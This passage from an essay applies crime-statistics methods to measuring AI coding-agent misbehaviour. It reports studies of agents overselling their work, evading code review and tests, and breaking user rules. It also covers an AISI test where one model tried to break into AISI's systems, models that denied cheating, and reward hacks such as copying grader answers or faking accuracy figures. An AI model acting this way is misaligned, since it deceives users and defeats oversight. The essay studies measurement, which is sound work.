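Whatever the cause, a gap that large can create a false trend. Suppose 90% of the sessions in a combined dataset come from public users one year and 50% the next, with the rest coming from a company like Transluce. The overall rate of monitor evasion would fall from 13.3% to 7.7%, even if the rate in each group stayed the same.

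This is also why Zhang warns against comparing models. Users chose which model to use and what to use it for, so the models worked on different, non-random sets of tasks. Opus 4.6 oversold its work in 34.5% of sessions and the newer Opus 4.7 in 17.4%. This gap may not mean that the newer model is better. There were only 46 sessions with Opus 4.7, so the gap could be due to chance, or Opus 4.7 may have been given easier tasks.

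Transcripts also leave a dark figure of undetected cases. Zhang found it hard to detect lies of omission, such as an agent saying that its code was ready without mentioning that it had skipped a required review. The researchers also couldn't see the full code, so they often couldn't tell how much a skipped test mattered.

### Choosing what to count

Both of Transluce's rates count a session once, however many times the agent misbehaved in it. Crime statisticians call this kind of measure prevalence and report it separately from the number of crimes. In the US in 2024, 1.45% of people were victims of violence, and those victims experienced an average of 1.6 violent crimes each.

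The share of sessions with cheating will rise if sessions get longer, even if agents cheat at the same rate per hour. If an agent has a 1% chance of cheating in each hour of work, it will cheat at least once in 2% of two-hour sessions and in nearly 10% of ten-hour sessions. Since agents are taking on longer tasks, the share could rise just because each session contains more work. Researchers should therefore also report cases per hour or per task.

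A rate also depends on how often agents had an opportunity to misbehave. *SWE-chat* reports that in most sessions the agent wrote either all of the code or none of it. An agent that wrote nothing had little chance to tamper with tests. Many sessions also had no check for the agent to evade. Dividing the number of incidents by the number of sessions with an applicable check would help, and Transluce's judge already has to identify those checks.

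### One user with 41 severe cases

The public sample contained roughly 95 severe cases of monitor evasion. One user accounted for 41 of them, and no other user had more than six. Without that user's sessions, the severe rate would have been around 1.1% instead of 1.9%. If that user left the dataset next year, the rate could fall by about 40% without any improvement in the models.

This is repeat victimization again, and the obvious remedy is a cap. Counting at most 10 severe cases per user would remove 31 of the 95. As in crime surveys, though, the cases removed would be real. Zhang suggests that this user had so many because their sessions contained explicit rules for code review. If so, the user may simply have had more rules for the agents to break. Researchers could publish capped and uncapped rates together, with the number of users each is based on.

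Concentration also makes the results less precise than the number of sessions suggests, because sessions from one user tend to be alike. Statisticians measure this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of sessions per user, and ρ is the correlation between sessions from the same user, which ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose 200 users contribute 25 sessions each and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 5.8, so the 5,000 sessions give about as much information as 860 independent ones. The margin of error on a rate of 14.7% grows from ±1.0 to ±2.4 percentage points. To avoid this, researchers could choose users at random, then take only a few sessions from each, much as the US survey chooses areas before addresses.

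### Sampling instead of waiting for complaints

An AI developer could run a much better survey than any government can, because it has a list of all the sessions on its servers. It could draw sessions at random every month, have a monitor read them, and publish the share that contains a hack. Publicity and reporting habits would not directly affect that figure.

The sample wouldn't have to be enormous. In the invented example at the start, the hack rate falls from 1% to 0.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual level of significance, an analyst would need about 35,000 independent sessions from each year, whether users ran a million sessions or a billion. Detecting a halving, from 1% to 0.5%, would take only about 4,700 a year. These figures assume that the monitor makes no mistakes, and its errors would need a separate correction.

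The sample could also help answer the survey's question about whether victims told the police. For every hack the monitor finds, the developer could check whether the user objected during the session and whether anyone filed a complaint. Researchers have already searched coding logs for such objections. In the invented example's first year, users notice 20% of hacks and report 5% of those they notice. A sample of 35,000 sessions would contain about 350 hacks, of which users would notice 70 and report three or four. The developer could estimate the share of hacks that users notice fairly well, but three or four reports are far too few to estimate the reporting rate, which would be even less reliable than the survey's figure for robbery. Some users will notice a hack only after the session ends, so the estimated share noticed would be too low.

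### Two monitors on the same transcripts

Developers will want to replace a monitor when a better model comes out, which may be every few months. At each change, they should run the old and new monitors together, as the Bureau ran two questionnaires.

They can do this more precisely than the Bureau could. The Bureau gave each household only one questionnaire, because answering one changes how a person answers the next. Running a monitor on a transcript doesn't change the transcript, so they can run both monitors on all of them.

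Suppose that the old monitor flags 100 of 10,000 transcripts, and the new one flags the same 100 plus 30 more. The flagged share rises by 0.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ±0.1. If each monitor had instead checked a random half of the transcripts, the old one would have flagged about 50 and the new one about 65. The estimated increase would be the same, but the margin of error would be about ±0.4, too wide to show that the monitors differed.

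The developer could then multiply the old series by 1.3 to join it to the new one. This has the same weakness as adjusting the old crime rates. If most of the 30 extra cases involve a trick that models learned only recently, the new monitor would have found few extra cases in earlier years, and the adjustment would make the past look worse than it was. The developer could avoid this by running the new monitor on a random sample of transcripts from each earlier year. If the developer has deleted those transcripts for privacy reasons, the overlap is the only link between the two series.

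### Adding new kinds of hack

Any useful list of hacks has to grow as models find new ones. Continuing to publish the original count avoids a break in the series, as it does when the definition of an incident widens. Statisticians in England and Wales did this when they added fraud and computer misuse to their total. Similarly, Truman and Tapp show vandalism on a separate line, so readers can subtract it.

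A developer could do the same when it starts counting agents that copy a known fix from a project's history. Searching earlier transcripts for this behavior would also show whether it was new or had gone unnoticed.

Adding categories is easier if the monitor first describes what the agent did and a separate rule then classifies it. Crime surveys work this way, so their statisticians can reclassify old incidents from the details on file. A monitor that returned only "hack" or "no hack" wouldn't record the details needed to do this. There should also be a category for suspicious behavior that fits no existing label. If that category grew while the familiar hacks declined, models might be switching to new kinds of hacks.

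### The trouble with volunteers

The main obstacle is getting a random sample. Public transcripts come from people willing to share them, who may differ from other users in what they build, how carefully they supervise agents and which models they prefer. Companies with confidential code are unlikely to share theirs. A larger public dataset would have a smaller margin of error but could be just as unrepresentative.

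The US crime survey also depends on people's cooperation, and more than half of those it tries to reach now don't take part. But the Bureau knows which addresses it chose, how many refused, and what the whole population looks like. With a dataset of volunteered sessions, nobody knows how many people could have shared theirs and didn't. If developers published basic facts about all their sessions, such as their length, model and programming language, researchers could partly correct for this by giving more weight to underrepresented types of session. This wouldn't help if volunteers differed from other users in ways that developers didn't record.

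A constant bias would still allow a reasonable estimate of the trend, as Quetelet argued for court records. But the mix of volunteers, and with it the bias, can change quickly. A popular new tool that makes sharing easy could bring in thousands of beginners, and a leak of private code could drive companies away.

Developers could keep private code on their servers by sampling their own logs and publishing only the totals. Outside auditors would need to check that the developers drew the sample at random and didn't leave out customers whose logs might look bad. Some customers' contracts may forbid even this, and agents that run entirely on a user's own computer leave no logs with the developer. In either case, researchers could copy the crime surveys more directly by inviting a random sample of programmers to record their sessions for a year or two, paying those who agree, and publishing how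 many refused.

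## Comparing two series that measure the same events

Police records and victimization surveys have different faults, so it helps to compare them. If an analyst restricts both to the same crimes, a real rise in crime should raise both counts by the same proportion. When one count rises faster than the other, something besides crime must have changed.

### Matching the offenses

The Office for National Statistics makes this comparison for England and Wales. Its July 2024 analysis starts from a "comparable subset" of offenses that both the police records and the survey cover: violence, robbery, theft from the person, domestic burglary, vehicle-related theft, bicycle theft, and criminal damage to homes and vehicles. It leaves out fraud and computer misuse because victims report so few of these crimes. Over three-quarters of the other offenses in the survey fall within the subset. The match is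 approximate because the police and the survey classify crimes differently.

The statisticians then keep only the survey incidents that the police knew about, whether from the victim, from someone else or in some other way. Without this restriction, the police count would rise relative to the survey whenever victims became more willing to call the police, and an analyst could mistake that for better recording. The last step is a division:

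divergence ratio = crimes the police recorded ÷ survey incidents the police knew about

The number of crimes and the share that the police hear about affect both halves of the fraction, so they cancel. If both sources cover the same victims, this leaves:

divergence ratio = police recording rate ÷ share of these crimes that the survey captures

If the survey captured all of them, the ratio would be the recording rate. The Police Foundation, a British think tank, gives the example of 8 recorded crimes for every 10 that victims reported, a ratio of 0.8.

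Between the years ending March 2003 and March 2024, survey incidents in the subset fell by 65%, from 4.1 million to 1.5 million. The police recorded 3.2 million crimes in the subset in the first year. The ratio of recorded crimes to survey incidents was 1.63 in 2024, which implies about 2.4 million recorded crimes, about a quarter fewer than in 2003. Someone who had only the police figures would have missed most of the fall.

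### An early warning

A problem was already visible in the ratio of recorded to reported crimes before inspectors audited the police in 2014. According to the Police Foundation's *Crime is up* (2018), from 1981 to 1999 police recorded between 5 and 6 crimes for every 10 that victims reported. The figure jumped to around 9 in 10 after a national recording standard took effect in April 2002, then slowly declined for about nine years after 2003/04.

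Both sources showed crime falling during that decline, so neither looked wrong on its own. But Full Fact's *Q&A* pointed out that police figures had fallen twice as much as the survey's figures for similar crimes since 2006/07. This suggested that the police were leaving out more crimes than before, and the 2014 audit later found that they were failing to record about a fifth. The comparison used existing data and didn't require anyone to listen to calls.

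The ratio then rose, passing 1 in the year ending March 2017. Newspapers reported a 13% increase in crime that year. In *Crime*, a post for the Office for National Statistics, Bell (2017) explained that this figure covered only police records and named better recording as the most important reason it conflicted with the survey.

### How the ratio can exceed 1

A ratio of 1.63 must partly reflect differences in what the two sources cover, because the police can't record more crimes than they hear about. The ratios for individual offenses in the year ending March 2024 help to locate those differences.

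| Offense | Low end of confidence interval | Divergence ratio | High end of confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 2.06 | 2.64 | 3.68 |
| Robbery | 1.22 | 1.92 | 4.53 |
| Theft from the person | 1.09 | 1.48 | 2.29 |
| Criminal damage to a home | 1.04 | 1.34 | 1.88 |
| Criminal damage to a vehicle | 1.03 | 1.24 | 1.56 |
| Vehicle-related theft | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| Domestic burglary | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
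| Bicycle theft | 0.64 | 0.79 | 1.04 |

The police count includes crimes against businesses and children under 16, but the survey doesn't. Companies kept about 16% of licensed vehicles in 2023, and reducing the police-to-survey ratio for vehicle-related theft by 16% lowers it from 1.20 to 1.01. Children suffer about 24% of violence, and adding them to the survey estimate lowers the ratio for violence from 2.64 to 2.01. The same adjustment for robbery leaves a ratio of about 1.5, but the survey finds so few robberies that the interval is wide and the true ratio could be 1.

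The rest of the gap for violence arises mainly because the survey undercounts domestic violence and caps the number of repeated attacks it counts. Excluding domestic violence from both sources lowers the ratio from 2.64 to 1.89. Using uncapped survey figures instead lowers it to 1.44.

The Office for National Statistics combined all three adjustments and also applied them to earlier years. The adjusted ratio for violence rose from 0.51 in the year ending March 2016 to 1.01 in the year ending March 2020. The police recorded about half as many violent crimes as victims said the police knew about in the first of those years, and about the same number in the last.

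In the audits, the recording rate for violence rose by about a third, whereas the adjusted ratio doubled. The audits took place in 2014 and 2021, so the years don't quite match. The uncapped survey figures are also very uncertain. If the 2020 estimate was as uncertain as the one for 2024, the true value of the adjusted ratio of 1.01 could have been anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.8. The ratio is therefore good evidence that recording improved, but the audits are a better guide to how much.

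A constant difference in coverage affects the level of the ratio but not its trend. The adjustment for children, for example, uses one average for 2015–2020, so it lowers every year's ratio by the same proportion. Temporary differences are more of a problem because they can distort the trend. The ratio for the year ending March 2023 was especially high, perhaps because some of the survey's answers covered periods going back to April 2021, when pandemic restrictions were still affecting crime.

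The ratio also can't show which of the two sources changed. *Is crime rising or falling?*, a 2019 chapter that compared both with hospital records of assaults, concluded that neither could serve as the benchmark for the other and that the survey was especially weak on rare, high-harm crimes such as those involving firearms. In England and Wales, the audits showed that police recording had changed.

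### The American disagreement of 2022

The two American sources appeared to contradict each other for 2022. The FBI reported that violent crime fell 2% from the year before, while the victimization survey showed a 75% rise. "Did Violent Crime Go Up or Down? Yes, It Did," a brief by the criminologists Richard Rosenfeld and Janet Lauritsen, discusses the discrepancy.

The survey's figure includes crimes that nobody reported to the police, so the two percentages don't describe the same events. The survey also assigns crimes to the year of the interview, which can come up to six months later, so many crimes from late 2021 counted toward 2022. Lauritsen and Lopez found that serious violence rose notably in the second half of 2021. The 2021 rate was 4.7 per 1,000 people by year of interview, but 6.1 by the year the crimes happened. If the 2022 rate were the same by either method, counting crimes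 in the year they happened would cut the rise from 75% to about 35%.

Some of the remaining gap may come from coverage, because police record crimes against some groups that the survey leaves out. The survey's staff also suspended some in-person interviews during the pandemic. The FBI's 2% fall is measured from a weak baseline, because many police forces sent no usable data in 2021.

Sampling error is another large part of the explanation. For 2023, the survey estimated serious violence reported to the police at 3.8 per 1,000, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 4.7. With margins that wide, the rates for two years have to differ by about a third before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Low rates also make changes look large in percentage terms, since an increase of 1 per 1,000 is a 33% rise from a rate of 3 but only a 10% rise from a rate of 10.

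Two sources can still disagree after they have been matched as closely as possible. For 2020, Lauritsen and Lopez kept only survey crimes that the police heard about and assigned them to the year they happened. The survey's rate was then 2.4 per 1,000, compared with 3.8 in the FBI's figures.

The sources agree much better over decades. Both show large declines in serious violence since the early 1990s, and from 2000 onward Lauritsen and Lopez found no sustained significant difference once they restricted the survey to reported crimes. Lohr also finds the two series close for most years from 2000 to 2019, though they have diverged somewhat since. A late interview moves a crime into the next year's count but doesn't remove it from the decade's, and a real trend accumulates over the years while random errors don't. A decline of 3% a year is too small to detect from one year to the next in a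 survey with a margin of about 24%, but after 20 years it amounts to 46%.

Later figures suggest that 2021 was the unusual year. The survey's violent crime rate declined through 2021, rose in 2022 and then leveled off through 2024, according to News From The States. If the 2022 figure had been a fluke, the rate should have fallen again afterward. Smaller differences between the two series continue, but they mean little. Police-recorded violence fell 6% between 2023 and 2024, from 393.9 to 370.8 per 100,000, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Crime Known to Law Enforcement, 2024* (2026). The survey showed no significant change, but it can't detect a fall that small.

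The confusion lasted partly because nobody had the job of resolving it. Lauritsen and Lopez report that no federal office investigated the discrepancy, and that in 2024 the FBI revised its figures for recent years without explaining how or why. They recommend giving one agency responsibility for publishing the police data and explaining any notable gap each year.

### Counting failures that developers object to

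The AI data closest to victims' complaints are the objections developers make while working with an agent. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 software projects. Of these, 14,789 came from SpecStory, a tool that saves developers' chats with agents, and date from September 2024 to April 2026. The other 5,785 came from *SWE-chat* and date from January to April 2026.

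They counted a failure only when the developer corrected the agent or pushed back in the chat. In one session, a developer asked an agent to confirm that a task was finished. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place and the feature worked. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column it needed.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each session and listed possible failures, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, it checked whether the quotations supported each claim and kept 16,118 of 29,896 claims. Over a third of the rejected claims assumed that the agent had not done something that it could have done outside the visible log.

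Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining cases and judged 93% to be genuine (95% interval: 89% to 96%). To look for missed cases, they rated 30 sessions from 0 to 2, where 2 meant the model had found every case. The average was 1.77, which is encouraging but does not measure the share of cases found. On a sample of 100 cases, the model's labels matched the experts' agreed labels 82% of the time on average, but only 64% for the severity of the damage. Claude Opus 4.8 ran the same procedure on 500 sessions and found 362 failures, compared with 340 for GPT-5.4.

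The count was more sensitive to the instructions than to the choice of model. When Tang and colleagues removed the list of reasons for rejecting a claim, the share of claims that survived the second pass rose from 56% to 74%. They checked 30 of the additional cases, and 27 were false. Making this change halfway through the period would have raised the count by about a third and created a break in series.

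The most common failure was breaking a rule the developer had stated, which occurred in 38% of cases. The agent misread what the developer wanted in 27%, reported its own work inaccurately in 23%, and wrote faulty code in 18%. A case could have several labels. In 90.5% of cases the only harm was lost effort and trust, while 11 cases caused damage that was hard to reverse.

Few of these cases are clearly reward hacking. An agent that wrongly reports success may be trying to pass off unfinished work, or it may have made a mistake. But the study records users' objections over more than a year, so it is useful for examining how complaints change.

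### A falling complaint rate

From February 2025 to April 2026, failures per user message fell significantly. The fitted line drops by 0.000264 failures per message each day, or about 12 per 100 messages over the whole period.

Part of that decline probably came from a shift toward command-line sessions, which became more common later in the period. Developers who worked with an agent inside a code editor objected to 13.2 failures per 100 messages, compared with 5.1 for those who used the command line. A complete switch from editors to the command line would have cut the rate by about 8 per 100 even if the agents hadn't improved, but the actual switch was partial, so it probably explains a smaller drop. Tang and colleagues repeat their analysis of failure types within each setting, but they don't report how the overall rate changed in each.

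The gap between the settings may come partly from differences in reporting. People who work in an editor tend to follow the agent's edits closely, while command-line users more often hand over a whole task. Editor users therefore have more chances to notice a failure and object.

Constraint violations, in which an agent breaks a stated rule, made up a growing share of failures overall and in each setting. The share of inaccurate self-reports also rose across all sessions combined, but not significantly within either setting. These reports were already more common in command-line sessions (27% of failures) than in editors (20%), so the shift toward the command line could account for much of the increase.

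A type of failure can become less frequent even as its share of all failures grows. Suppose failures fall from 10 to 5 per 100 messages while the share involving inaccurate self-reports rises from 20% to 28%. Inaccurate self-reports then fall from 2.0 to 1.4 per 100 messages.

Tang and colleagues also point out that developers often fix a problem without commenting on it, and do so more for some failures than others. A developer may correct a small bug by hand but complain when an agent ignores an explicit instruction. If developers increasingly fixed small bugs themselves, the share of complaints about faulty code would fall and the share about broken rules would rise, which is the pattern in the data.

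### How often users stay silent

Invisible failures are common in ordinary chatbot use. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a language model examine 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found a failure in 62,557 of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no open sign that anything was wrong. In most of the conversations, the user sent only one message and had no chance to complain. In longer conversations, users did not comment on about half of the failures. Newer models failed much less on a sample of the same prompts, but most of their failures would still have been invisible by this measure.

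*A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reports that 85.6% of failures were invisible among the least fluent users and 22.1% among the most fluent. A change in who uses a model can therefore produce a false trend. Suppose the least fluent users experience 80% of all failures and the most fluent experience the rest. Then 27% of failures draw some visible reaction. If the split becomes even, 46% do, so visible failures rise by 70% although the total hasn't changed.

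Changes in the kind of work agents are given can have a similar effect. Anthropic found that the share of agentic coding sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half over seven months. A developer who is debugging usually reruns the program to see whether the fix worked, so a false claim of success is easy to catch. Less debugging could therefore lead to fewer complaints about false claims even if agents made them just as often.

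Researchers also define complaints differently. In the first release of SWE-chat, developers pushed back in 41% of turns, under a definition that includes supplying missing information or redirecting the agent. Tang and colleagues' rate for command-line sessions is about an eighth of that. They required evidence that the agent had departed from what the developer asked for or meant, and they could group several objections under one failure.

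### A comparable subset for coding agents

The Transluce study ran a monitor on sessions from SWE-chat whether or not the developer complained. Together with Tang and colleagues' work, it is a first step toward a divergence ratio for AI, with complaints replacing police records and the monitor replacing the survey.

Tang and colleagues found about 3,640 inaccurate self-reports, or 17.7 per 100 sessions. Zhang reports that agents oversold their work in 34.7% of the public sessions. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.51, which might suggest, perhaps misleadingly, that developers object to about half of all overselling.

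That conclusion would be wrong. The monitor did not cover the SpecStory sessions, which make up 72% of Tang and colleagues' data. Tang and colleagues also counted every failure, so a session with three false claims could add three to their total, whereas Zhang counted each session once. The definitions also differ, because Zhang's judge flags an agent that says tests passed without having run them, even if they would have passed and the developer had no reason to object.

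A comparable subset would contain only SWE-chat sessions that both teams examined, with each session counted at most once. Both teams would need to use the same definition of a false or unverified claim. They should also exclude claims made after the developer's last message, since the developer could not have objected to those in the chat.

Monitor evasion would be harder to match. Tang and colleagues count ignoring a request not to ask for confirmation as a constraint violation, though it doesn't weaken any check, so researchers would have to pick out the violations that involved tests, code review or similar safeguards.

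An analyst could then divide the number of sessions in which a developer objected to overselling by the number of all sessions in which the monitor found it. This would estimate the share of overselling that draws an objection, which is a combined detection and reporting rate. To test Tang and colleagues' method, she could keep only the monitor's cases in which the developer objected, as the Office for National Statistics keeps only incidents known to the police. The share of those cases that also appeared in their data would be the method's recording rate.

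The ratio would become most useful over time. In this invented example, two different changes produce the same fall in complaints among 5,000 sessions.

| | Monitor finds overselling | Developer objects | Share that draws an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,500 | 600 | 40% |
| Year 2, if agents oversell less | 1,125 | 450 | 40% |
| Year 2, if developers object less | 1,500 | 450 | 30% |

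Complaints fall by a quarter in both versions of year 2. A steady ratio suggests that agents improved, while a falling ratio suggests that developers noticed fewer of the hacks or stopped complaining about them. The ratio could also fall because the monitor became more sensitive, so researchers should use the same monitor on both years' transcripts.

Even a steady ratio would not be conclusive, because both counts would fall together if agents learned to make false claims that neither developers nor the monitor could recognize. Agreement between the two series is much stronger evidence when they are unlikely to miss the same cases.

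The monitor isn't independent of the complaints. Zhang notes that the researchers could sometimes judge an agent's work only by how the user reacted. A monitor that relies on the same reactions will detect overselling more easily when the user complains, which makes the share of overselling that draws a complaint look too high. The researchers could test for this by hiding the user's later messages and running the monitor again.

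Changes in the dataset also make trends harder to interpret. Between its April and September 2026 releases, SWE-chat grew from 205 projects to 707, and the share of sessions using Anthropic's Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%. The share of agent-written code that survived into the finished work rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. That increase could reflect better agents, different developers or both. Following the same projects across releases would remove much of this uncertainty. SWE-chat also misses sessions where the developer abandoned all of the agent's work, so some of the worst failures are probably absent from both the complaints and the monitor's results.

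The monitor found overselling in about 1,660 public sessions, already enough for a useful estimate of how often developers object. If they objected in 40% of these sessions, the margin of error would be about ±2.4 percentage points, or somewhat more because sessions from the same developer tend to be alike. For the roughly 86 severe cases, the margin would be about ±10 points, too wide to track modest changes.

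Zhang has published only an overall rate for each behavior, not monthly rates, so nobody can yet calculate how the ratio changed. But both teams have put data from individual sessions online. If researchers can match the sessions, they could calculate a first ratio for early 2026 without collecting new data. They could then repeat the calculation on each later release, using the same monitor and definitions.

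## Asking offenders, and asking models

An offender knows about a crime even when no victim or police officer does. Criminologists therefore run self-report surveys, which ask people what offenses they have committed. Some researchers have begun to ask AI models the same question at the end of a session.

### What people admit to

Austin Porterfield published the first results from a self-report survey of delinquency in 1943. He took 55 offenses from the juvenile court records of the Fort Worth area in Texas and asked 337 students at three Texas colleges whether they had committed any of them. Every student had, though few had ever come into contact with the authorities. Four years later, Wallerstein and Wylie surveyed 1,698 adults about their behavior before the age of 16, and 64% of the men and 29% of the women admitted at least one of the 14 felonies listed. *The Self-Report Method for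 Measuring Delinquency and Crime* (Thornberry and Krohn, 2000) reviews these studies and the half-century of work that followed.

Police and court data had suggested that crime was concentrated among the poor. In the 1950s, James Short and Ivan Nye surveyed high school students and found few significant differences in delinquency between social classes. But their questions were mostly about trivial offenses. The most serious theft on the list involved things worth less than $2, and no question covered violence. The highest answer students could choose was "often", so someone who had stolen five times looked the same as someone who had stolen 50 times. In 1980, Delbert Elliott and Suzanne Ageton included serious offenses and let young people report how many times they had offended, and their results on social class were closer to the official data.

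People also report things that aren't crimes. Some respondents listed hiding a classmate's books as theft, and others listed roughhousing with a sibling as serious assault. Later surveys therefore ask people to describe what they did, and researchers discard the trivial cases.

### Checking answers against police records

Researchers can test whether people answer honestly by checking whether they report offenses the researchers already know about. In one US national survey of young people, respondents failed to report 32% of the offenses for which police had arrested them. When researchers accepted looser matches, such as a "mugging" for an armed robbery, the figure was 22%. Elliott and Harwin Voss found that California high school students reported 83% of the offenses in their arrest records and were more likely to leave out serious offenses than minor ones.

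Candor may also differ between groups. In two major studies, Black males reported fewer of the offenses in their official records than other groups did. A later study in Pittsburgh found no consistent difference. Thornberry and Krohn point out that the errors could be in the police records, since a mismatch between two flawed sources doesn't show which is wrong.

These checks cover only offenders whom the police caught. Someone who already has a record may have less to lose by admitting an offense, so the checks may not show how honestly people report crimes the police don't know about. Martin Gold tried to get around this by asking young people's friends about the young people's offenses. Of those whose friends had described delinquent acts, 72% admitted to delinquency, 17% concealed it, and the rest were unclear.

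### Arrestees and urine tests

Drug use allows a much better check, because a urine test works equally well on honest and dishonest people. From 1988, a US government program interviewed people who had just been arrested and asked them for a urine sample. About 90% agreed to the interview and 80% to the test. Thornberry and Krohn give these results for men in the program's first year:

| | Reported use | Tested positive | Reported ÷ positive |
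|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana, New York | 28% | 30% | 0.93 |
| Marijuana, Philadelphia | 28% | 32% | 0.88 |
| Marijuana, Houston | 15% | 43% | 0.35 |
| Cocaine, New York | 47% | 74% | 0.64 |
| Cocaine, Philadelphia | 41% | 72% | 0.57 |

The last column gives an upper limit on candor, because some of the men who reported using a drug may have tested negative. New York's arrestees were fairly open about marijuana but much less so about cocaine, and Houston's arrestees weren't open about even marijuana.

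The gap for cocaine was still there 25 years later. The *ADAM II 2013 Annual Report*, which covers the program's successor, shows that 27.7% of men arrested in Manhattan tested positive for cocaine, but only 12.2% reported using crack in the previous 30 days and 5.7% reported using powder cocaine. At most 17.9% reported using either, even though the question covered a much longer period than the few days for which urine tests usually detect cocaine. For marijuana, 41.8% tested positive and 45.5% reported using it.

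*Accuracy of Self-Reported Drug Use Among Offenders* compared individual arrestees' answers with their drug test results from 2007 to 2010. For use of any drug in the past 72 hours, the answers and test results agreed with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Accuracy varied with the drug and with the arrestee's age and race.

### When candor changes

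If people's candor stayed constant over time, a survey would understate offending but still get the trend right, as Quetelet hoped court records would. But average candor can change when the mix of offenders changes, even if each group is as candid as before. Suppose that 64% of cocaine users and 93% of marijuana users admit their drug use, roughly New York's ratios in 1988. If a city has 700 cocaine users and 300 marijuana users, 727 of the 1,000 will admit it. If it later has 300 cocaine users and 700 marijuana users, 843 will. Reported drug use rises by 16% although the number of drug users hasn't changed.

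How researchers ask the question can matter even more. Roger Tourangeau and Tom Smith asked adults whether they had ever used drugs. When an interviewer read out the questions and entered the answers, 44.8% said yes. The figure was 58% when people typed their own answers and 66.3% when they also heard the questions through earphones. A survey that switched from interviewers to earphones between one year and the next could show a 48% rise in reported drug use without any change in behavior.

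Interviewing the same people repeatedly can also make them less forthcoming. The National Youth Survey interviewed the same young Americans every year from 1976. Because they had started at different ages, Thornberry could compare 15-year-olds in their first interview with 15-year-olds in their fourth. The share who admitted stealing something worth $5 to $50 was 50% lower in the fourth. A separate survey that questioned new students each year showed no such general decline in offending. A later analysis found that most of the year-to-year changes were not statistically significant, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Even so, it could easily be mistaken for a fall in theft.

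### Five models in hacking tests

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study in which it measured what models did and then asked them about it. In each test, a model must break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters, and rules set out which systems and methods are allowed. AISI did not prompt the models to cheat. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or broke a rule to reach the goal by a shortcut, whether or not the shortcut worked.

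A language model monitor read every run, including the tested model's reasoning where AISI had access to it, and labeled individual actions and the run as a whole. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases of cheating that staff had found by hand. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that each model had 475 runs. The counts below follow from those figures.

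| | Runs with attempted cheating | Share of runs | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% | ±3.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% | ±3.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% | ±2.6 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% | ±2.4 points |

AISI found that cheating did not clearly rise or fall with capability, and concluded that training methods, including alignment training, strongly influence how often a model cheats. The differences between the three OpenAI models are small enough to be due to chance. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview is probably not due to chance, though the margins of error would be wider if runs on the same task tended to have similar results.

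AISI calls its rates lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. The monitor may also have missed more attempts by some models than by others, since the models cheated in different ways. The OpenAI models mostly searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems that weren't the target, while the Claude models more often got around the restrictions of their test environment.

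A security alert revealed one case without help from the monitor. AISI had set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model working on it triggered the alert when it wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. Like a urine test, such an alert doesn't depend on the subject's honesty.

### What the models said afterward

The models did not reliably acknowledge trying to cheat when AISI asked about their conduct, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Even when a model acknowledged an action that AISI counted as cheating, it often described the action as allowed, possibly because it had misunderstood the rules. METR (2026) also noted in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that the model tended to cheat and to conceal misbehavior.

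A model could accurately describe every command it ran and still answer that it had not cheated, because whether it took an action and whether the action was wrong are separate questions. Crime surveys ask respondents to describe what happened and then classify the answers using a written rule, and the same method works for models. Without it, a new version that identified rule violations more accurately might report more cheating than its predecessor even if it cheated less. Some models do identify a hack when asked about it directly, as o3 did when METR questioned it.

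These candor figures also rest on few cases. If a model admits to half of its attempts, the margin of error is about ±12 percentage points with GPT-5.4's 67 cases and ±16 with Claude Mythos Preview's 37. A new version would have to be about 20 points more or less candid for anyone to be confident of the difference.

### What the visible reasoning shows

Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and a monitor can search it for signs of cheating, but AISI found that this often fails too. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the cheating action in 87% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of an unauthorized action in 40%. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis because it didn't have full access to their reasoning.

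The figure for Opus 4.7 may not be a sign of concealment, because the model controls how much reasoning it writes before each action and often writes none. If a developer introduced this feature in a new version, a monitor that relied on the written reasoning would find less cheating, and the model would seem to have improved.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* seems to point the other way. Among models that show their reasoning, Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of hacking episodes. In one run, o3 had to search a large log file for certain records. It found a folder of the grader's data and copied the answers from there, which took two steps instead of about eight. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that would check its work and saw that the program never opened the trained model it asked for. DeepSeek-R1-Zero then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file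 as the trained model. In its reasoning, it described this as producing a valid submission in limited time.

Neither explanation is an admission. A rationale in Thaman's sense is a stated reason for taking the shortcut, and the models typically presented it as ordinary efficiency. This is compatible with AISI's finding that models describe their cheating as wrong less than half the time, because a model that treats a shortcut as sensible can explain it openly and later deny wrongdoing. The two studies' figures on reasoning are also fairly close for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose reasoning showed some sign of the unauthorized action in about 60% of cases. Opus 4.7 is the exception because it seldom wrote any reasoning at that point.

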